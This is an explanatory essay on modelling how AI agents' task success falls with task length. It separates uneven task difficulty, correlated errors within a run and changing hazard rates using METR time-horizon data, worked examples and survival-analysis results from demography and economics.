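# Separating correlated errors from uneven task difficulty in AI success data

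## What task-success data record, and three reasons success falls with length

An AI agent works on a computer by itself, writing code, running commands and reading the results until it finishes a task or stops. Researchers test agents on tasks of many lengths and count how often they succeed. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. At least three things can cause this, and the remedy depends on the cause. If an agent sometimes starts with a bad plan, a second try may succeed. If the task is beyond the agent, a second try won't help. If the agent becomes less reliable the longer it works, cutting the work into shorter pieces may help more than retrying.

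### What the records contain

Much of the debate rests on public data from METR, a research non-profit. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and their example tasks vary widely in length. The shortest is a three-second multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person nine minutes, writing a script to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 79 families of related tasks in the suite.

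A run is one attempt at a task, and a step is one action or subtask within a run. A scoring program marks each run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a naturally continuous score, such as the speed of a program, METR sets the pass mark at about the level of human performance. A run that went wrong in its first minute and a run that broke down just before the end both count as zero, so the scores don't reflect partial progress.

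A task's length is its human time, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR pays professionals to make timed attempts, typically about four per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable measurement and uses an expert's estimate instead. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured times. In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of four. Two tasks labelled "one hour" may therefore differ a good deal in length, apart from any difference in how hard they are for an AI.

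METR typically has about eight runs for each pairing of agent and task, though its current procedure launches six, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, counts 24,008 runs in the Time Horizon 1.1 release. The table that Nguyen and Fithian analyse has one row per run, which gives the agent, task, run number, outcome and human time, but not the steps the agent took. Transcripts of what an agent did exist for some runs. Kwa and colleagues read 63 transcripts of failed runs and sorted the failures by type, but they did not score every step.

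Nguyen and Fithian used METR's Time Horizon 1.1 data, and Zhao used both that release and its predecessor. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since presented new METR measurements, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

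### A baseline of independent steps

Averaging the outcomes at each length gives the success curve, $S(t)$: the share of single runs that succeed on tasks with a human time of $t$. The simplest account of why it falls treats a task as a chain of $N$ steps. The agent must get every step right, each step succeeds with the same probability $p$, and no step affects another. The chance of finishing is then

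$$S = p^N.$$

With $p = 0.99$, an agent completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 50% of 69-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. Success falls with length even though the agent is as reliable at the last step as at the first. Halving the failure rate per step, from 1% to 0.5%, doubles the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, from 69 steps to 138.

The chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far, is the *hazard*. If the hazard at step $n$ is $\lambda_n$, the chance of finishing is the product $(1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\cdots(1-\lambda_N)$, and the baseline is the case in which every $\lambda_n$ equals $1-p$. METR measures length in minutes, so the continuous version is more useful. There the hazard is the rate at which the curve falls, relative to its current height:

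$$\lambda(t) = -\frac{S'(t)}{S(t)}.$$

If the hazard is a constant $\lambda$, this becomes $S'(t) = -\lambda S(t)$, and the only solution with $S(0)=1$ is the exponential curve $S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$. Its half-life is $\ln 2/\lambda$. If each step of the 99%-reliable agent corresponds to one minute of human time, the half-life is 69 minutes, so the agent completes half of the 69-minute tasks and a quarter of the 138-minute ones. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that METR's agents have roughly constant hazards, but he and others have since argued that the hazards decline.

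Applying this mathematics to METR's curve requires an extra assumption. The concept of a hazard comes from survival analysis, where a researcher might follow the same patients for years, but METR's one-hour and two-hour results come from different tasks. To apply it *within* a task, we have to assume that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption and points out that data like METR's cannot test it.

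### METR's logistic curve and its horizons

METR itself fits a different curve. For each agent it estimates two numbers, $h$ and $\beta$, in

$$S(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

At $t = h$ the fraction equals one half, so $h$ is the agent's *50% time horizon*: the human time at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. It measures the size of the tasks, and says nothing about how long the agent itself works, which is usually much less. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls on either side of $h$. Setting $S(t)$ equal to any success rate $q$ and solving for $t$ gives the horizon at that rate:

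$$t_q = h\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t_{0.8} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Take an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.8. Its 80% horizon is $120 \times (1/4)^{1.25}$, or about 21 minutes. (Nguyen and Fithian use logarithms to base 2 instead of natural ones, and on their scale the same slope is 0.55.)

For the same agent, with a half-life of two hours, the exponential baseline instead gives an 80% horizon of about 39 minutes, roughly a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, a gentler slope than one constant hazard shared by all tasks would produce. Part of the gap may come from the logistic form, which predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole fit. To show the effect, Barry changed every outcome on tasks under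 15 minutes to a success in Claude Opus 4.6's results. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9 even though the altered results were strictly better.

Errors in the human times also carry over to the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) objects in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that METR treats those times as exact and leaves out people's failed attempts. Accounting for the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%.

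### Three departures from the baseline

The baseline assumes that all tasks of one length are equally hard, that steps fail independently, and that the hazard stays the same throughout a task. Each assumption can be false even if the other two hold.

Tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty, and the differences may persist from run to run. This is called *task heterogeneity*. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, eight independent runs of a task would all succeed or all fail less than 1% of the time. So GPT-5's 50% success rate at this length is closer to reliably completing half the tasks than to having an even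 chance on each. Different agents also tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 according to Kwa and colleagues, although some of that correlation arises because long tasks are hard for all of them.

Survival analysts often write heterogeneity as a multiplier on a shared hazard. Task $i$ has the hazard $Z_i\lambda_0(t)$, where $\lambda_0(t)$ is the basic hazard shared by every task and $Z_i$, called the *frailty*, is not directly observed. A task with a frailty of 2 has twice the basic hazard at every moment. This form is convenient, but as *Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis* (2026) explains, it cannot represent one case in which the risk comes early and another in which it comes late.

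*Within-run correlation* is dependence between the steps of a single run. For example, an agent that misreads a file format early in a run may write several faulty functions as a result. In 12 of the 31 failed GPT-4 runs that Kwa and colleagues read, the agent kept repeating actions that had already failed. The same happened in 2 of the 32 failed runs they read from o1, a later OpenAI system. These runs show that errors can cluster, but because the sample includes only failures, it doesn't show how strongly they cluster in general.

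The effect on success can be large. Suppose that nine runs in ten start with a sound plan and never fail, while the tenth starts with a bad plan and gets each step right with probability 0.9. Over all runs, any given step succeeds 99% of the time, as in the baseline. But the agent completes 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%, because the errors are concentrated in a few runs, and further errors in a run that has already failed don't lower the success rate.

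With a *changing hazard*, the chance of failure at each step depends on how far the run has progressed, in every run of the task and whatever the plan. METR describes the typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. An agent that loses track of its earlier attempts would be more likely to fail at each successive fix. If the hazard is 0.5% per step for the first 50 steps and 1.5% for the next 50, the agent completes 37% of 100-step runs, the same as with a steady 1%. But 78% of its runs are still free of error at the halfway point, compared with 61% under the steady hazard. The hazard can also fall, for instance if most of the risk is in setting up unfamiliar software and the rest of the task is routine.

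### What "correlated errors" can refer to

Writers use "correlated errors" for dependence at three different levels of the data.

The broadest grouping is the task family. An agent that fails one data-conversion task will probably fail the others in that family too, so 20 tasks from one family carry less information than 20 unrelated ones. To account for this, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. When it computes confidence intervals, it resamples whole families first, then tasks, then runs.

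Runs of the same task can also agree more than chance would suggest. The *intraclass correlation* measures this agreement as the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of one task. GPT-5's results near its horizon give a rough value. If runs of the mixed third of the tasks succeed half the time, then across all the tasks a single run also succeeds half the time, and two runs of the same task both succeed with probability $1/3 + 1/3 \times 1/4 = 5/12$. Two unrelated outcomes would both be successes a quarter of the time. The intraclass correlation is the excess over that quarter, divided by the variance of a single outcome, which is also a quarter: $(5/12 - 1/4)/(1/4) = 2/3$. The probability that $r$ independent runs of a task all succeed is called pass^r and can be estimated from repeated runs; the 5/12 here is pass^2.

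Across all the agents in METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs were unanimous, either all passes or all failures. A model with independent outcomes and one success rate per length predicted about 60%. Uneven task difficulty is enough to produce such agreement, since all the runs of a task face the same difficulty. But Zhao says runs could also agree because they were launched together and share an infrastructure fault, or because the agent's choices are nearly deterministic.

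The narrowest level is the steps within one run, where a bad plan causes errors. Agreement between runs is not evidence that these steps depend on one another. If an agent makes a new plan, good or bad, for each run, the steps within a run are dependent but the runs are still independent. The table also records only one pass or fail per run, so it doesn't show the steps directly.

### Identification, and why more data may not help

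Some uncertainty in METR's results comes from having too few tasks. On its newer, larger task suite, METR estimates the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The upper end of that interval is 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times on the older suite. More long tasks would presumably narrow the interval further.

A quantity is *identified* by a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it uniquely. For example, knowing only that two numbers add up to 10 isn't enough to work out what they are, and measuring the sum more precisely doesn't help. Knowing their difference as well would be enough.

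Different patterns of hazard can produce the same success curve. Zhao derives the logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 from tasks whose hazards fall during the run, from tasks whose hazards stay constant, and from tasks whose hazards rise, using a suitable spread of frailties each time. The resulting curves are identical at every length, so running ten thousand more tasks once each would trace the curve more precisely but wouldn't show which of the three patterns produced it. To choose between them, a researcher needs another kind of record, such as a second run of the same task, the same task at several lengths, or a score for each step.

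## One success curve produced by three different causes: a worked example

Suppose an agent completes 63% of 10-step tasks and 47% of 20-step tasks, and a single wrong step fails a run. Uneven task difficulty, within-run correlation or a changing hazard could each produce these figures. The three processes below produce them exactly, and their success rates are also identical at every other task length.

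In process A, the tasks differ in difficulty. At any given task length, the agent gets each step right with probability 0.99 on half of the tasks and 0.90 on the other half. A task's per-step probability stays the same each time the agent tries it.

In process B, all tasks are alike, but the agent draws a good or bad plan with equal probability at the start of each run. It keeps that plan until the run ends, getting each step right with probability 0.99 if the plan is good and 0.90 if it is bad.

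In process C, neither tasks nor plans differ, and the hazard falls during every run, from 5.5% at step 1 to 3.7% at step 10 and 2.3% at step 20.

### How the three curves come to match

Under A and B, a single run has an even chance of either reliability, so

$$S(N) = \tfrac12(0.99)^N + \tfrac12(0.90)^N.$$

This gives $S(10) = (0.904 + 0.349)/2 = 0.627$ and $S(20) = (0.818 + 0.122)/2 = 0.470$.

Process C takes its hazard at each step from that curve, $\lambda_n = 1 - S(n)/S(n-1)$. The factors $1-\lambda_n = S(n)/S(n-1)$ multiply to $S(N)$, because each numerator cancels the next denominator. This works for any success curve, so a changing hazard can match any curve the other two causes produce.

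Under A, the hazard falls because runs on hard tasks tend to fail sooner, so the surviving runs are increasingly on easy tasks. Half of the runs begin on hard tasks, but only 14% of the runs still free of error when step 20 begins are on hard tasks. The failure rate at that step is therefore 0.14 × 10% + 0.86 × 1%, or 2.3%, although no task has become safer. Under Process C, every run has that 2.3% failure rate at step 20.

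Repeated runs of a 10-step task look like this:

| | A: tasks differ | B: plans differ | C: hazard falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 0.627 | 0.627 | 0.627 |
| Two runs both succeed | 0.470 | 0.393 | 0.393 |
| Exactly one of two succeeds | 0.314 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| At least one of three succeeds | 0.861 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| All three succeed | 0.391 | 0.246 | 0.246 |

### What a second run adds, and what retries achieve

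Under A, two runs of the same task share its difficulty, and the probability that both succeed is $\tfrac12(0.904^2 + 0.349^2) = 0.470$. This equals $S(20)$, because two successful 10-step runs of one task require 20 correct steps at the same reliability. Under B the second run has its own plan, and under C it starts again with the same schedule of hazards, so in both cases the first result doesn't help predict the second. The probability that both succeed is then $0.627^2 = 0.393$. The intraclass correlation is 0.33 under A and zero under B and C, so with enough tasks, two independent runs of each can distinguish A from the other two.

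The difference affects how much retrying helps. Suppose a reliable checker, such as a good test suite, recognises a correct result, and the agent gets up to three tries. Under B and C, all three fail with probability $0.373^3 = 0.052$, so the agent succeeds 95% of the time. Under A it succeeds 86% of the time, because 87% of failed runs are on hard tasks. A second try therefore succeeds only 42% of the time, and a third, after two failures, only 36%. The agent needs six tries under A to do as well as it does in three under B or C. But A is better for a user who needs the agent to succeed every time, since all three runs succeed 39% of the time instead of 25%.

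Real agents vary widely in this respect. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, an agent called Astra attempted 50 tasks five times each at a low-effort setting. It fully succeeded on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two in four runs, and on six in none. Single runs succeeded 87.2% of the time, and Astra solved only 88.0% of tasks at least once in five tries. If its chance of success had been 87.2% on every task, it would have solved practically all of them within five tries. The split is even sharper than in process A, where runs on hard tasks still succeed about a third of the time.

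Retries helped more in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), where a coding agent called DeepSWE-preview succeeded in 34.4% of single runs. Over five runs, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time. If all the tasks had been equally difficult and the runs independent, those last two figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. So outcomes did vary from run to run, but the tasks also differed widely in difficulty.

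### Why different plans and a falling hazard look the same

Further runs of the same tasks can't distinguish B from C if the record of each run stops at the first failure. Let $T$ be the step at which a run first fails. Under both processes, the chance that $T$ is greater than $n$ is $S(n)$, and the runs are independent, so any list of failure steps, from any number of runs of any number of tasks, has the same probability under B as under C. With a million runs of one task, we could estimate the falling hazard very precisely, but we still couldn't tell whether the hazard falls within each run or whether runs with bad plans drop out early.

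In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, a Qwen agent scored 0.80 on its first run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on its third, while a Gemini agent scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70 on the same task. These differences could come from better plans in the high-scoring runs or from bad luck at the riskiest steps in the low-scoring ones. A third agent, Doubao, scored 0.10 all three times, so it seems more likely that it can't do the task.

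Scoring the steps after an error would help distinguish B from C. Under B, an error at step 1 suggests a bad plan, so step 2 fails 9.2% of the time after one. If the steps in C are independent, step 2 fails 5.3% of the time whatever happened at step 1. Copying a run partway through and letting the copies continue separately would also distinguish the two, because under B the copies share a plan.

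The remedies also differ. Under B, a reviewer who rejected every bad plan before work began would raise success on 10-step tasks from 63% to 90%. Under C there are no bad plans to reject, so the same effort would be better spent on reducing failures in the first few steps.

### Why uneven reliability slows the decline

Each step succeeds with probability 0.945 when averaged over good and bad tasks, or over good and bad plans. An agent with this success rate on every step and independent errors would complete $0.945^{10} = 57\%$ of 10-step tasks and $0.945^{20} = 32\%$ of 20-step tasks. The agents in A and B both complete 63% of 10-step tasks and 47% of 20-step tasks, so their success falls more slowly with task length even though their average step is no more reliable.

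This follows from Jensen's inequality. For two or more steps, the function $p^N$ is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, so the average of its values at two points is higher than its value at their average. If reliability $p$ varies between tasks or between runs, then

$$E[p^N] \ge (E[p])^N,$$

where $E$ denotes an average. The inequality is strict whenever $p$ really varies. If the agent carried on after mistakes, it would make 0.55 errors per 10-step run on average in either case. Under B those errors fall on 37% of runs, and under independence they fall on 43%.

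*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example with two steps that each fail 5% of the time. If the steps are independent, at least one fails in 9.75% of runs and both fail in 0.25%. With the correlation measured in the paper, both fail in 1.67% of runs, so the share with at least one failure drops to 8.33%. Correlation helps here because a chain needs every step to work. Engineers usually worry about correlated failures because they think of backup systems, in which only one part needs to work. Retries are backups of this kind, so correlation between them does harm, as in process A.

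The inequality above assumes that a good plan is good throughout, and it can fail when that isn't true. Suppose half of the plans give a reliability of 0.99 for the first five steps and 0.90 for the next five, while the other half do the reverse. Every run then succeeds with probability 0.562, slightly below the 0.568 expected under independence. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) makes the same point about fluctuations that compensate for one another. Positive correlation between every pair of steps doesn't guarantee the inequality either. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification* constructs a case in which every pair is positively correlated, yet the chance of at least one failure is 0.96, compared with 0.875 under independence. A stronger condition, called association, is sufficient. It requires any two quantities that never decrease as more steps succeed to have a covariance of zero or more. Processes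 A and B both satisfy it.

*Grounded Scaling* also argues that success must eventually fall exponentially whatever the correlation, provided that no environment is perfectly reliable. This is not true in general. If reliability is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the chance of completing $N$ steps is $1/(N+1)$. This chance is about 9% for 10 steps and 1% for 100, and in the long run it falls much more slowly than any exponential.

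If the hazard changes during a task, success on longer tasks can be higher or lower than a forecast from shorter ones. In process C, success on 10-step tasks is 0.627, so a constant hazard would give a forecast of $0.627^2 = 0.393$ for 20 steps. The actual figure is 0.470 because the later steps are safer. If the hazard were instead 1% per step for the first ten steps and 5% per step for the next ten, the forecast would be 82% and the actual figure 54%.

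### The inference from fast decay to correlated errors

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) reach a conflicting conclusion in *Beyond pass@1*. They tested ten agents, each built on a different open-weight language model, on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They ran each agent three times per task in each of two setups, collecting 23,392 runs in total. They grouped the tasks by how long they take a human: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30), long (30 to 120) and very long.

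Khanal and colleagues assume that a long task has about four times as many steps as a short one. If steps fail independently at a constant rate, the success rate on long tasks should be the fourth power of the rate on short ones. The Qwen3 30B agent completed 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% of long ones, but it completed 22.2%. Mistral Nemo completed 53.5% of short tasks and 12.1% of medium ones, where the prediction was 28.6%. Khanal and colleagues take these shortfalls as evidence that errors are positively correlated, because a confused agent tends to stay confused.

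A mix of good and bad plans would have the opposite effect, raising the result above the forecast. In process B, the forecast for 20 steps is 0.393 and the result is 0.470. By Jensen's inequality, $E[p^{4N}] \ge (E[p^N])^4$, so the result is at least as high as the forecast for any mixture of reliabilities. A result below the forecast therefore needs another cause, strong enough to outweigh any benefit from correlation.

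The error in the derivation is easiest to see with two steps. Khanal and colleagues correctly observe that positive correlation increases the variance of the number of errors in a run. They infer that fewer runs will be free of errors. But at the same average, a larger variance can mean more runs with many errors and more with none. For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \mathrm{Cov},$$

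where Cov, the covariance, is positive when the outcomes are positively correlated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a coin toss as an illustration. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time and so does the pair, whereas multiplying the two rates gives a quarter. The upper bound that Khanal and colleagues derive would allow at most 29% here, so it already fails for two steps.

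Their results don't show a general shortfall either. Eight of the ten agents did better on long tasks than the fourth power of their short-task success rate would predict. The predictions average 46%, and the actual results average 50.5%. The other two agents, GLM-4.5 Air (79% against a predicted 81%) and Qwen3 30B, did worse than predicted. On medium tasks, six of the ten fell below the square of their short-task rate. Average success dropped steeply from 76% on short tasks to 60% and 51% on the next two groups, then stayed flat at 52% on the last. Uneven reliability or a falling hazard could produce that shape, although the groups contain different tasks.

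The factor of four is also uncertain. It fits the software examples in the paper, where a short task takes 4 to 6 steps and a long one 15 to 25. But some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 steps. Measured by the time a person needs, a long task is at least six times as long as a short one. With a factor of six, the prediction for Qwen3 30B would be 19%, below the 22% it achieved.

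When an agent does fall short, the cause may be a rising hazard, long tasks that are harder from the first step, or limits on steps and tokens that cut off more of the long runs. Khanal and colleagues cite early failures as further evidence for correlated errors. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. Failures that early seem more likely to reflect harder openings than the lasting effects of previous mistakes.

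The mistake about direction affects their advice, which is to prioritize reducing the correlation between errors over reducing the error rate. In process B, removing the correlation while keeping the 5.5% error rate would lower success on 10-step tasks from 63% to 57%. They also expect that cutting a long task into short segments, each started fresh, would bring success close to the short-task rate. But every segment has to succeed. DeepSeek V3 completed 92.9% of short tasks and 79.8% of very long ones, and four segments as hard as short tasks would all succeed only 74% of the time.

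Splitting a task into segments helps when something checks each segment. Under process B, an agent that gets three tries at each half of a 20-step task finishes 90% of the time, compared with 85% if it gets three tries at the whole task.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it measures the same segments alone and in chains. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single segments. If failures were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. The benchmark uses separate segment rates for each agent and each simulated environment, so differences between environments can't explain the gap. Success that clusters within sessions, as in process B, would explain it, and so would a hazard that falls as the agent learns the environment. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, because an agent can fail some segments and still pass a chain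 if the final result and certain critical earlier checks are correct.

### Errors that only follow earlier errors

Khanal and colleagues are probably right that confused agents tend to stay confused, but if one error is enough to fail a task, what happens after that error can't change the success rate. The chance of finishing without an error is the product, over all steps, of each step's chance of succeeding *given that every earlier step succeeded*, and that product doesn't include the chance of success after an error.

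Suppose an agent has a 5.5% chance of failing each step until its first error and a 50% chance afterward. It completes 57% of 10-step tasks without error, the same as an agent whose errors are independent and occur on 5.5% of steps. But it averages 1.5 errors per run, which is 15% of steps. Someone who measured that 15% and assumed independence would predict a 20% success rate.

The effect of clustering on the chance of a clean run depends on what stays fixed. Concentrating errors in fewer runs raises that chance if the average step error stays fixed. Making later errors more common doesn't change it if the hazard before the first error stays fixed.

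The result is different when agents can repair their mistakes, as they often can in software work. If one error makes the next more likely, the agent is less likely to recover, which lowers final success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that edits by SWE-agent, a coding agent running on GPT-4, eventually succeed 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit may have made the next one harder, or the failures may come from files that are harder to edit.

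### The same problem in demography and economics

Demographers have also faced the choice between A and C. *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (Vaupel, Manton and Stallard, 1979) develops life tables for populations whose members differ in frailty. Frail people tend to die first, so the survivors are more robust at each later age. The population's death rate therefore rises more slowly with age than the risk to any one person, and standard methods underestimate how fast individuals age. The paper's calculations with Swedish mortality data suggested that this error could be important, especially in old age.

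*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) illustrates the effect with released prisoners. The rate at which they return to crime falls with time since release. This can happen because each person gradually reforms, but it could also happen with two groups whose risks stay constant, as in process A with people in place of tasks. In the example, 80% have a hazard of 0.06 and 20% have a hazard of 0.01. The combined hazard starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 by time 75, as the high-risk group returns to crime and leaves the sample.

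A companion chapter, *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, points out that any population of people with different risks has the same survival curve as some population of identical people. A forecaster interested only in totals can therefore ignore the differences, but someone choosing a treatment can't, because its effect may depend on individual risks. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* explains that randomised trials don't remove the problem. If a treatment lowers the risk of frail people only, both the treated and the untreated group come to consist mostly of robust people. The measured benefit then shrinks with time even though the treatment's effect on frail people hasn't changed. A comparison of two agents' failure rates late in a task could mislead in the same way.

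Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, give a formula for the size of the effect. The rate of change of the population's hazard equals the average rate of change of individual hazards, minus the variance of those hazards among the survivors:

$$\frac{d\bar\mu}{dx} = \overline{\frac{d\mu}{dx}} - \sigma_\mu^2.$$

Since a variance can't be negative, differences between individuals always pull the combined hazard down. In process A, individual hazards don't change, and their variance at step 1 is $0.045^2 = 0.0020$. The combined hazard falls by 0.0021 between steps 1 and 2, which differs slightly from the variance because the formula is for continuous time. If every individual's hazard rises, but by less than the variance, the combined hazard still falls.

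Economists faced a related problem in explaining why people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) distinguishes two explanations. In *true state dependence*, unemployment itself changes a person's prospects, for instance through lost experience. In *spurious state dependence*, it has no such effect, and people with past unemployment are more likely to be unemployed again because they were always at higher risk. Preventing short spells of unemployment would have lasting benefits only in the first case.

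Heckman explains the difference with urns of red and black balls, where drawing red means the event occurs. Each person draws repeatedly from their own urn. If the urns start with different mixtures and people replace every ball they draw, those who drew red before will tend to draw red again, although no draw affects the next. If everyone starts with the same mixture but adds extra red balls after drawing red, each red draw makes later reds more likely. In another version, the contents change at random after each draw, whatever its colour. Past draws then help to predict the next one, but they become less informative with time.

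Under process A, errors look dependent even though no error affects any other. Pooled over all tasks, step 2 fails 9.2% of the time after an error at step 1 and 5.3% of the time after a success. The gap disappears when we compare only runs of the same task. Under process B it would remain, because runs of the same task can have different plans.

Heckman credits Bates and Neyman, who studied accident-prone workers in 1951, with showing that the two explanations can't be separated without a history of events for each person. Even then, an analysis that ignores lasting differences between people will overstate the effect of past events. Heckman found that earlier employment did affect later employment among married women past their childbearing years, but that estimates that improperly handled lasting differences between women greatly exaggerated the effect.

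*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* raises the same concern about AI agents. In repeated runs of the Toolathlon benchmark, an unusual tool call was associated with a 22.7-point rise in the chance that the next call would also be unusual. That comparison controls for the task, so uneven difficulty can't explain the rise, although a bad plan could still have caused both calls. Most of the other evidence the paper reviews doesn't control for the task. In one pooled dataset for predicting which runs will fail, almost every comparison used to calculate the accuracy score is between runs of different tasks. Among runs of the same task, the early predictions were hardly better than chance.

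## What fitted curves can and cannot show: the METR dispute

When researchers began fitting survival curves to METR's data, they also began to debate whether an agent's hazard falls as it works. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) started with the simplest curve, an exponential, which has a constant hazard, and drew it over METR's logistic curves for six agents. The exponential fitted some agents better than the logistic and others worse, but overall it did about as well with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord thought this simplicity made the constant hazard a sensible default, though he had not formally compared the two curves and called for such a comparison.

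With an exponential curve, the 80% horizon has to be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 = 0.32$ times the 50% horizon. METR had estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. He also took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, and that agents are not very good at recovering when a subtask goes wrong.

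The later dispute is about a point Ord made in a footnote. Some tasks are probably easier than others per minute, so the hazard of the pooled curve could decline even if the hazard within every task were constant.

### The Weibull fits

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the standard next step in survival analysis when a hazard may change with time:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{\kappa}{s}\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{\kappa-1}.$$

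The scale $s$ stretches or shrinks the whole curve. The hazard is constant if the shape $\kappa$ is 1, rises with $t$ if $\kappa$ is larger, and falls if it is smaller. With $\kappa = 0.6$, the hazard drops by 24% each time $t$ doubles. Hamilton estimated $\kappa$ to be below 1 for every agent. Zhao reports values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading agents and about 0.37 for the people METR timed.

These results led Ord to conclude, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all. He changed his mind because $\kappa$ was significantly below 1 for every agent. The better fit alone didn't persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He also noticed that $\kappa$ had hardly changed as agents improved over the years, so their progress had come almost entirely from the scale parameter.

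Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low $\kappa$, like humans, because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average. Instead, its $\kappa$ was similar to the other agents'. He suspected that noise explained the discrepancy, since there isn't much data on any one agent.

### Curves that agree in the middle

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's curve, which statisticians call log-logistic because it is logistic in the logarithm of time. Each curve fitted better for seven agents by the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing fits. According to Ord, the log-logistic curve fitted slightly better overall.

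Barry tried a wider range of curves in his March 2026 note for METR. Some were variations on the logistic, including one that capped success at 99.5% and one that gave all agents the same slope. Others had thicker tails, or followed a moving average of the data without assuming any formula. For every agent and task family, Barry fitted each curve to the agent's runs on the other families, then scored its predictions for the family left out. The logistic curve with a shared slope predicted best. The Weibull curve, most of the other logistic fits and one of the moving-average methods did about equally well.

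Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the advantage of a shared slope in their own cross-validation, where it beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 scores. If estimating a slope for each agent makes predictions worse, the differences between those slopes are probably mostly noise. This may also explain Ord's puzzle about Opus 4.5.

The table compares three curves, each with a 50% horizon of two hours. With a slope of 0.83, the log-logistic curve is exactly as steep as the Weibull curve at the horizon.

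| | Exponential | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 15-minute tasks | 92% | 82% | 85% |
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| Success on 16-hour tasks | 0.4% | 9% | 15% |
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 104 seconds | 6 seconds | 29 seconds |

Between one and four hours, the last two curves differ by about one percentage point, which is far too little to detect with a couple of hundred tasks. But their 99% horizons differ by a factor of almost five. The gap is wider in the fits to METR's data, where Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. On very short tasks, the chance of failure is roughly proportional to $t^{\beta}$ under the log-logistic and to $t^{\kappa}$ under the Weibull. Since $\kappa$ is smaller than $\beta$,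 the chance of failure falls more slowly under the Weibull as tasks get shorter.

Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he thinks the main lesson is that 99% horizons are very uncertain. Kwa and colleagues don't trust their data to estimate even a 95% horizon. A user who needs 99% reliability should therefore test the agent on many short tasks of the relevant kind rather than extrapolate from either curve.

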